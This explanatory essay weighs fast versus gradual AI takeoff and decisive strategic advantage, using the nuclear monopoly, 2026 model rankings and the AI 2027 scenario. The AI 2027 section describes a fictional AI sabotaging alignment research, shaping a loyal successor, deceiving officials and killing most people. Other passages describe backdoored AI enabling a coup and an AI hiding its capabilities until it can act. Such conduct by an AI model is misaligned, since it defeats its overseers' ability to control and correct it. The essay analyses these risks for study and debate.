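In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated the effects of a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities in about thirty days (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*). The committee assumed that every bomb would reach its target and left the likelihood of this to a separate study. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths, another 4 million casualties and a loss of 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity, which the country could later rebuild.

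The committee did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. It thought that bombing would make most Soviet citizens more united and more willing to fight, and that the Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, at least until it ran short of fuel. The committee still wanted to use the bomb early in any war, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly. It considered the bomb a major part of a larger war effort, but not a way to win the war by itself.

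The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a first strike while the American monopoly lasted. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would give up its bombs and an international agency would control uranium and nuclear technology everywhere. The great powers would lose their United Nations vetoes on the matter. Stalin refused because he saw that the Soviet Union and its allies would be outvoted.

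### Why no domination followed

For most of the monopoly, the lead was too small for the United States to dominate the Soviet Union. Thirteen bombs could have killed a great many people, but they would not have been enough to conquer a country that had recovered from losing much of its territory and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. By 1949 the United States could have devastated the Soviet Union, but if Harmon and colleagues were right, it would still have had to fight a long war on the ground.

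American leaders also chose not to attack. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Luisa Rodriguez in a November 2025 interview that these leaders doubted the public would tolerate a preemptive strike, did not want another war and did not want to look like the aggressor. Their restraint matters most for the years just after the monopoly ended, because Bostrom thought the United States might still have had a decisive military advantage then. In 1950 it had about 60 bombs for every Soviet one. Norris is more skeptical of the American advantage, arguing that over the whole arms race the Soviet Union eventually matched every American advance and the United States never exploited its superiority.

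The size of the American lead is hard to separate from the decision not to use it. The United States built 4 bombs in 1947 and 123 in 1949. A government set on conquest might have tried to build that many sooner, so the stockpile may have been small partly because nobody in charge wanted to conquer the world.

American restraint is also weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because a nuclear war of conquest would have killed millions of people and might have failed. Bostrom imagined a country so far ahead that it could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without hurting anyone. Leaders who refused to start a nuclear war might still be willing to do that.

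The American monopoly shows that a country can be the only one with nuclear weapons for four years and still lack a decisive strategic advantage. It doesn't refute Kokotajlo's original claim, because four years is far less than thirty. It is also weak evidence about small projects. Grace noted that even if the United States could have dominated the world, it was already a large part of the world, and a small group inside it would have had a much harder time.

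### AI and nuclear deterrence

A country that wants to dominate the world now faces several rivals with a second-strike capability, which did not exist in 1945. These rivals can suffer a nuclear attack and still retaliate devastatingly. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has limited power to coerce Russia on anything the Russian government considers vital.

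Winter-Levy and his colleague Nikita Lalwani told Rodriguez that AI might remove this obstacle by helping an attacker find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons, disable the networks leaders use to order a launch, or intercept the missiles that survive. They doubt that any of these methods would work well enough.

Submarines are the hardest target. Seawater blocks radar, background noise hides faint sounds, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors and direct underwater drones, but the defender could respond with jamming and decoys, such as loudspeakers that play recordings of a submarine. The attacker also has to find every submarine at the same time, because a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If the attacker has a 95% chance of finding each of ten submarines, and these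 chances are independent, it has only about a 60% chance of finding them all.

Missile launchers on trucks are more vulnerable. Satellites already collect more images than analysts can study, and AI is well suited to searching them. But the defender has cheap countermeasures, including nets over roads, dummy launchers and faster trucks. Lalwani and Winter-Levy consider a cyberattack on command networks perhaps the most plausible method. But the attacker cannot rehearse it against the real target, so a president would have to gamble on a system that nobody had fully tested. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, also considers launch on warning, in which a country that detects an attack fires its missiles before the enemy can destroy them. An attacker would have to blind or delay the warning system as well.

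The speed of takeoff matters here because defenders need time to adapt. If AI improves faster than they can respond, their weapons may be vulnerable for a period, and they might not know it. A rival that fills the ocean with sensors will attract attention, but one that gets much better at analysing its existing satellite images may not. However, armies are slow to adopt new technology, and they test it carefully when a mistake could start a nuclear war.

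These objections make a disarming strike look very difficult for any government using foreseeable methods. They are weaker against a large technological leap, and Winter-Levy accepts that AI might invent methods nobody can now anticipate. Several of the objections also concern nervous presidents and slow bureaucracies, which might not restrain AI systems acting for themselves. Even a successful strike would not guarantee political control. The United States lost the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite having far better technology than its opponents.

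### What states might do

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect the first country to build superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage and keep control of its AI. Supporters of the extinction doctrine also expect superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage, but they expect humanity to lose control of the AI, which would then hold that advantage itself. Supporters of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much of people's work without enabling one country to defeat all the others.

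The prospect of dominance is an argument for racing to build superintelligence. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". But four years of nuclear monopoly did not let the United States impose its will on the Soviet Union, so his case requires superintelligence to be a greater advantage than the bomb was.

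Rivals may act before a leading project builds superintelligence. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who expect great powers to stop one another from building it. These powers would begin with cyberattacks on data centres and might go on to bomb the centres or their power supplies. This resembles the preventive war that Russell and von Neumann discussed, except that the attack would come before the weapon exists and would target machines rather than cities.

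Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this danger undermines the case for racing. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states put their own survival first, a country about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack. They also argue that racing makes the winner more likely to lose control of its AI or damage its own democracy.

They conclude that the countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so neither can rely on the other's promise to stop. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to stop if it believes the other will stop too. The countries then need a way to check on each other, which is hard but not hopeless. The conclusion depends on governments sharing this view of the risks. A government that expects to keep control of its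 AI, and to win before anyone can attack, may still prefer to race.

### Power through obedient AI

The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and plant operators. The military directed them, the government directed the military, and the government answered to American voters, who were then about a tenth of the world's adults. Anyone who wanted to use the bomb to rule the world would have needed many of these people to cooperate.

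An AI that does whatever its operators tell it would make much of that cooperation unnecessary. It would also leave a leader with fewer partners to fear. Human conspirators have reason to fear each other, because if sixty people out of a hundred can seize power from the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can later seize it from the remaining twenty-five. Bostrom thought that fear of this gives everyone a reason to respect the existing rules.

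Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups" in a country that has won an AI race. Suppose the country's AI runs its drones, cyber defences and intelligence service, and an engineer has secretly added a backdoor, a hidden instruction that makes the system obey him. He could use it to take control of the government within hours and, through the country's lead over its rivals, perhaps of the world. Security and the constitution would have failed, but the AI would still be aligned with the engineer, because it has no aims of its own and would do exactly what he intended. A head of government who already commanded the AI lawfully could do the same thing without a backdoor.

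In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse list AI-enabled autocracy as a separate challenge. They think AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. If it took four years, the thirty years of progress in Kokotajlo's original standard for decisive strategic advantage would take a little over fourteen months. A government or company that could keep a lead of that length might then meet his standard, though he explains in a later correction why the lead would be hard to keep.

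People with that much power might still decline to rule. In 2019 Kokotajlo imagined a project that succeeds in aligning its AI, which would be as obedient as the engineer's. The project could take over the world, but instead it helps the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

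## The frontier AI companies since 2019

No AI company has had a monopoly comparable to the one the United States had on the atomic bomb. For most of the time since 2019, several developers have worked at or near the frontier of general-purpose AI, and in recent years the best model has usually been only months ahead of the next company's. People often cite this record as evidence against foom, but how much it counts depends on what each side predicted beforehand.

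### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

After Hanson, the best-known gradualist was Paul Christiano. In February 2018 he predicted a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling over four years before it first doubles in one year. By the same reasoning, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would still have nearly the same effect on economic growth and military power. Annual economic growth should therefore pass through something like 30% on its way from 3% to 3,000%. He thought most technologies had developed this way, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

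Investors have a reason to fund the intermediate steps towards powerful AI. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train an AI that merely transformed the economy, and collected six months of enormous profits. If investors see this coming, they will fund many projects early. By the time AI becomes dangerous, those projects will already have found the easy improvements, and a small team will struggle to leap ahead.

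Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. He expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to arrive before AI that is great at it. In 2021 he described AI doubling the speed of the whole field's research, then doubling it again in perhaps six months and again in three, a pace few people would call slow. He also gave about a one-in-three chance that he was wrong and takeoff would be fast, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

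### Yudkowsky's replies in 2021

Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in September 2021, and the two men then argued in an online chat. He accepted that weaker versions usually come first, but he doubted that they come early enough, or matter enough, to give much warning. For example, an almost-critical nuclear reactor existed an hour before the first critical one, and nobody ran a cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and 10% of its transactions the year before Bitcoin.

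Yudkowsky relied most on the example of chimpanzees, which share at least 95% of the human brain's design but have had far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could make them much better at both. He argued that AI companies do select for usefulness, and would already have made any change that simple. Yudkowsky replied that humans still prove that a small change in design can bring a very broad gain in ability, whatever evolution was selecting for.

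He also expected little warning from the economy. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, but approval takes far longer, and regulators would also hold back self-driving cars and automated house-building. An AI might also hide what it could do. If it could conceal only 95% of its activity from its operators, it would have a reason to wait until it could conceal everything before acting, so a small gain in ability could produce a sudden change in behaviour.

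On locality, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about money. Christiano expected companies to put trillions of dollars into AI, and thought it would be hard for anyone to pull ahead in a field that spent even hundreds of billions. Yudkowsky thought important inventions often begin as odd prototypes at the edge of a large field, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did, so one team might spend a billion dollars on the right approach before anyone else had spent a hundred million. He allowed that dangerous AI could instead come from a gold rush with dozens of competitors, and expected everyone to die in that case too, but he thought this fit the history of technology less well.

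Companies have rushed to invest in AI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. But competition has not reduced every lead. Christiano guessed in 2021 that rivals would soon catch up with the chip designer Nvidia, yet American AI companies still relied on its chips in July 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

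Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to bet against each other because both expected fairly steady progress until shortly before the end. After their debate, forecasters on the website Metaculus lowered the probability of Christiano's claim about doublings by about four points, to 69%. Months later the two agreed on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave AI a somewhat higher chance of winning it by 2025 than Christiano did. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores, and the companies announced them within three days of each other. The result slightly favours Yudkowsky on the pace of progress, but the close timing fits Christiano's expectation of a crowded field.

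### Who has led, and by how much

OpenAI led for much of the early period. It released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and GPT-4 had no clear equal for about a year after its release. Since then the lead has changed often.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one capability score. OpenAI's o1 had the highest score from December 2024 until 31 March 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it by about two points. Sixteen days later, OpenAI regained the lead with o3, by about two and a half points. The highest score was rising by roughly 14 points a year, so each of these leads equalled about two months of progress. Each score has a margin of error of a few points, so the order of the models is uncertain.

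Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* gives the ranking for January 2026, and its *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* gives the ranking for February. The later figures come from Artificial Analysis.

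| Date in 2026 | Leading model | Best model from another company | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), 50 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic), 49 | 1 |
| February | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google), 57 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), 53 | 4 |
| 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 58 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 57 | 1 |
| 18 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), about 62 | 3 |

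Only the gaps within a row are meaningful, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests. Raschka (2026) warns that scores from two versions of the index may differ because of the new tests as well as the models. For example, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 at the start of September, but this does not mean it is better than Fable 5.2.

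Anthropic was ahead in June and September, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon briefly took first place at the end of October. The lead passed between companies at least four times in 2026.

By mid-November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top three places in the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Anthropic's model first of 74. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second, five points above GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon was third with 61 points and was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). On 27 October, Google's best model in the index had been eight points behind the leader. Three weeks later the gap was four points, even though the top score had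 risen by seven.

The overall ranking also hides variation between tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the October version of the index, five companies, including Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot, each had a model that led at least one of its nine tests. A different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, ranks first on 206 tasks from a rival benchmark, covering fields such as chip design, biology and finance, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

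### How long followers take

Open-weight models give another measure of the lag. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, found that open-weight models caught up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about sixteen months after its release, and with GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after its release. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months.

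Matching a milestone is easier than catching up with the leader. When GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 at 51 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. The three lags also come from different sets of tests, so the apparent trend is rough. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months.

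Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in some abilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag at six to seven months for cyberattack and defence skills, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of flat-pack furniture. The British government's AI safety institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

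The gap between the United States and China is similar. Every model to set a record on Epoch AI's scale since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months.

Some analysts express the same gap as a percentage, which can make it look much smaller. ChinaTechNews reports that the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. By October the figure was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. Later that month, the best Chinese model on the new Intelligence Index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, 21% below the leader's 58.

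The choice of tests explains much of this difference. Artificial Analysis found that the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the old version of the index and 12 points behind on the new one. When the leading models get nearly everything right on a test, weaker models can score close to them without being nearly as capable. The new version also relies more on private questions, which developers cannot train their models to answer. Measuring the gap in months makes it less sensitive to the test's scale, though it still depends on which abilities the test covers.

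### The pace of progress

Progress at the frontier sped up while the lead was passing from one company to another. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has since advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this method.

Other measures also show fast progress. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) brought forward some changes to its index because models were improving quickly. It dropped one well-known test of scientific reasoning because the best models had little left to gain on it. For the October version, it removed 30 questions from a set of 70 research-level physics questions, after seven leading models had each answered those 30 correctly in all five attempts. Scores on the furniture test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. OpenAI's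 cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra did, at roughly 15% of the cost per task.

So speed and locality can vary separately. Reasoning models more than doubled the pace of progress, which might have let one company pull far ahead of the others. But the method spread and all the frontier companies sped up. Google held the record on Epoch's scale less than seven months after OpenAI introduced reasoning models.

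The speed of progress still has some effect on the size of a lead. A four-month lag equals two points when the frontier gains six points a year, and nearly five when it gains 14. Epoch measured an even larger gap of eight points between open and closed models, perhaps because the best closed models have recently improved faster than the long-run average.

Christiano defines takeoff speed by the growth of world output, which none of these figures measures. Output is still growing by a few percent a year, and the four-year doubling in his definition has not visibly begun.

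### What the rankings miss

Public rankings can only compare models that outsiders can test. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it until the following March, so for seven months its real lead was larger than anyone could measure. Tech Jack Solutions notes in a summary of Epoch's research that, because of unreleased models, open-weight models could be more than four months behind. A company that kept its best model for its own research could look level with its rivals while it pulled ahead. The rivals have unreleased models too, so the true gap might also be smaller than the public one.

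Computing power matters as much as the choice of model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the October index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost about ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is far larger than the gap between the top companies. A company with many chips can therefore get much more ability out of the same model, and could reserve it for its own researchers.

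Parity among the three or four companies that can afford so many chips is also more fragile than parity among hundreds would be. A merger, a government takeover or a cut in the chip supply could leave one project far ahead without any breakthrough. That project would be too large to fit the original foom scenario, but it might be just as dangerous.

The most important limit is that foom was a prediction about what happens after AI becomes good enough at improving itself. Companies might stay level for years and separate only when AI takes over most AI research, a possibility that the AI 2027 scenario explores. A short lead might be enough at that point. If capability doubled in less than a month, a leader that stayed two months ahead of four equal rivals would be more capable than all four combined.

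### Does parity count against local takeoff?

It does, but only to the extent that parity was less likely if the local view was right. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that in 2019 someone thought it equally likely that one project would eventually pull far ahead (the local view) and that several would stay close together (the distributed view). This person gave near-parity up to now a probability of 0.5 on the local view and 0.9 on the distributed view. Bayes' rule then gives

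P(local | parity) = (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.36

The probability of the local view falls substantially, from 50% to about 36%, but someone who took local takeoff seriously in 2019 should still take it seriously.

The answer depends heavily on the first number. Someone who expected an obscure team to build dangerous AI from an odd prototype might have given parity among big companies a probability of only 0.2, and should now be down to about 18%. Someone who expected the companies to stay level until a threshold might have said 0.9 and has no reason to change their mind, but only if they expected this at the time. In 2021 Yudkowsky called the gold rush possible but less typical of how technology develops, so 0.9 looks too high for him.

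Applying the rule again for each year of parity would also be a mistake, because the years are not independent. The companies stay close together each year because they hire from the same pool of researchers, use similar methods and buy similar chips. Once those causes have operated for a few years, another year of parity would be unsurprising on either view. Seven separate updates with these numbers would therefore overstate the evidence against the local view, reducing its probability to less than 2%.

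### Parity and the other three claims

The pace of progress is better evidence about fast takeoff than parity, which has almost no bearing on it. Progress on Epoch's scale jumped from 6 to 14 points a year, which shows that a single new method can speed up the whole field and makes a fast takeoff somewhat more plausible. However, progress has been roughly linear since then, with no sign yet of the runaway curve that an intelligence explosion would produce. The combination of very capable AI and ordinary economic growth fits both Yudkowsky's expectation that economic output would give little warning and an early stage of Christiano's forecast, so it does not yet favor either view.

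How parity affects decisive strategic advantage depends on who would hold the advantage. Parity makes it less likely that the owners of any one company will dominate the world, since their rivals have nearly the same tools. The United States has a longer lead over China, at seven months, but Kokotajlo's original standard was thirty years of ordinary progress. The US lead would meet that standard only if progress were about fifty times as fast as in the past and the lag didn't shrink. Parity offers no protection if AI systems from several companies hold the advantage as a group.

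Parity doesn't remove the first critical try either, and it may leave people less time to prepare for one. A company that finds a dangerous fault in its best model can stop and study it, but a close rival may reach the same level within weeks or months. Open-weight developers may follow a few months later, and Semafor points out that users can remove the safeguards from these developers' models. Yudkowsky similarly predicted in 2021 that if one project saw the danger and backed off, somebody else would go ahead.

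## The AI 2027 scenario and automated AI research

*AI 2027* (2025) describes month by month how a close race between AI companies might change once AI takes over AI research. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote the scenario for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the scenario.

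### The scenario

The leading AI company in the scenario is OpenBrain, a fictional American firm. In late 2025 its competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain trains its models to be especially good at AI research, because the more of its own research it automates, the faster it can make progress.

AI 2027 expresses the benefit as a multiplier on algorithmic progress, meaning improvements that get more capability out of the same computing power. With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier leaves out the gains from buying more chips, which AI 2027 estimates account for about half of AI progress.

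| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best AI | Multiplier | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a strong coder that fails at long tasks | 1.5 | Several public models match OpenBrain's previous one |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the top human research engineers | 3 | China steals Agent-2 a month later |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 | American rivals approach OpenBrain's January level in July |
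| August 2027 | Agent-3, after further improvement | 25 | The Chinese project is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 | The Chinese project is still two months behind |

The Chinese project, DeepCent, starts about six months behind OpenBrain and shortens its lag to two months, partly through theft. But the two-month lag represents far more progress than the original six-month lag, because at a multiplier of 25, OpenBrain makes over four years of ordinary algorithmic progress in two months.

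In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research. Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. Those who want to continue point out that DeepCent is only two months behind. The scenario then splits into two endings.

In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 wins the trust of nearly everyone in the US government. The United States and China both build robot armies on the advice of their AIs. The American and Chinese AIs then negotiate a peace treaty that requires both countries to switch to a jointly designed successor. The treaty is a sham, and the successor serves only the two AIs. It kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

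In the second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds a model whose reasoning people can read. The new model's multiplier is only 20, compared with Agent-4's 70, so OpenBrain loses its lead. The American president then closes the AI projects of five trailing companies and has them sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20% to 50%. By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, with a multiplier of 200 to DeepCent's 150. It eventually builds an aligned superintelligence, which a small committee controls. The Chinese AI secretly betrays its own government, and the world ends up with a federal government under obvious American control.

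The takeoff is fast by clock time in both endings. It is not quite local, because OpenBrain is already a giant company and DeepCent stays close enough for its AI to bargain over the future. The decisive strategic advantage is held jointly by AI systems in the first ending and by a few people, through an obedient AI, in the second.

### Later revisions

The authors have changed their dates several times. By January 2026 they expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Kokotajlo said their timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published" and had since become a bit longer. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the forecasts for 2025 with events and found that measurable progress had been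 about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%.

In April Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) introduced a new way to estimate when an automated coder will arrive, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled their speed, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings,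 or about 21 months, giving a date in the spring of 2028.

The starting value of the speed-up is very uncertain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a study that found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which the researchers believed was too low, and a survey in which Anthropic staff put it at 4 times. The update also acknowledges that the scenario was clearly wrong to have China merge its AI projects by mid-2026, although its six-month lag for Chinese models was roughly right.

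The latest revision relies on work by METR (2026), a research organisation that tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release to help judge whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic. By November METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if so, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. This means an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI.

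A forecast that moves from the 2030s to 2027 in ten months is very sensitive to new evidence and could move again. The group behind the scenario does not want it to come true at any date. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the group's proposed alternative, *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. In July, Thomas Larsen, another of the scenario's authors, made a similar case in Axios' *First look* (2026), saying that development should take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

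### The software feedback loop

In AI 2027, AI improves its own software in a loop that can run without any new chips. In Bostrom's ratio, optimization power is the research effort, which grows as AI improves. Recalcitrance also grows, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Whether progress speeds up depends on which grows faster.

Economists and forecasters summarise this comparison in one number:

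*r* = doublings of software efficiency gained per doubling of cumulative research effort

Software efficiency is the capability developers get from a given amount of computing power. Suppose they have put 1,000 researcher-years into improving it so far. If another 1,000 would double software efficiency, *r* is 1, and if they would quadruple it, *r* is 2.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that software twice as efficient does twice as much research a day. Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the one before, but the AI workforce has meanwhile become 2^*r* times as productive. So

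time for the next doubling of effort ÷ time for the last one = 2 ÷ 2^*r* = 2^(1−*r*)

If *r* is 2, each round takes half as long as the one before and brings two more doublings of efficiency, so progress accelerates. If *r* is 1, every round takes the same time and growth is exponential. If *r* is 0.5, each round takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, so progress slows even though AI does all the work. Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor had a similar threshold at *k* = 1, but software with *r* below 1 keeps improving, at a slowing pace.

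In 2025 researchers at Forethought used a central estimate of about 1.2 for *r*, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each round is about 13% shorter than the last, so the eleventh takes about a quarter as long as the first. At 0.4, each round takes about one and a half times as long as the last, and at 3.6 about a sixth as long. The range therefore includes everything from a steady slowdown to an abrupt acceleration. *r* should also fall as software approaches the limits of what the hardware can do.

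### Computing power as the bottleneck

The main objection to this model is that AI research needs experiments as well as researchers. To test an idea, researchers usually have to train an AI model with it, which takes time on expensive chips. A company could run a million copies of a brilliant AI researcher, but their experiments would still have to wait for the same chips. If experiments take up a third of research time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, research becomes at most three times as fast.

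Kokotajlo and his co-authors took the objection seriously. In March 2027 of their scenario, OpenBrain has a workforce equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times normal speed, but its multiplier is only 4. In September, the company runs 300,000 copies of an AI better than any human researcher, at about 50 times human speed, and its multiplier is 50.

The AI 2027 team thinks that multipliers much above 25 require better research taste than any human has. Research taste is the ability to choose problems and experiments well and to draw the right conclusions from the results. It helps with the bottleneck because a researcher who picks the right experiment first doesn't need to run the others. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* quotes the team's warning that without better experiment selection, "we'd hit sharply diminishing returns". Much of the dispute is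 therefore about whether AI can learn to choose experiments much better than people do.

Other delays would remain even with more researchers. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model left out the time it takes to train new AI models with the improved methods. Including that time made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower, and the project wrote that it might have missed similar factors.

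### Evidence on AI research skill

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments. It gave 20 models eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each tested model could only design experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI, the same in every attempt, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one advanced chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, with at least two on each task, and the best human attempt on each task became the standard.

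Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as this human standard (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for the human attempts. The efficiency of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

This ability, which the bottleneck objection makes most important, is improving quickly. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of the computing power used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models have improved more in how soon they reach good answers than in how good their best answers are.

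Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI check 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas. None contained a component that was not already in the research literature, but none of the human experts' submissions did either. The tasks may simply reward combining known methods carefully, which is also a large part of ordinary AI research.

Real research rarely has such a clear target. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. They also noticed that the best human experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

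AI seems weaker at choosing which problem to work on, which TasteVal does not test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to judge which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for the researchers with one another. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

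Jaffe and Sherburn then used their result to update Tom Cunningham and colleagues' economic model of the feedback loop. In that model, the loop sustains itself only if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability scale raises research effort by more than about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated a rise of about 9%, but had left out research taste. With taste included, the loop sustains itself under most of their assumptions, as long as AI directs every experiment and the company spends nothing on human researchers. If human researchers still receive a third of research spending, the loop sustains itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.

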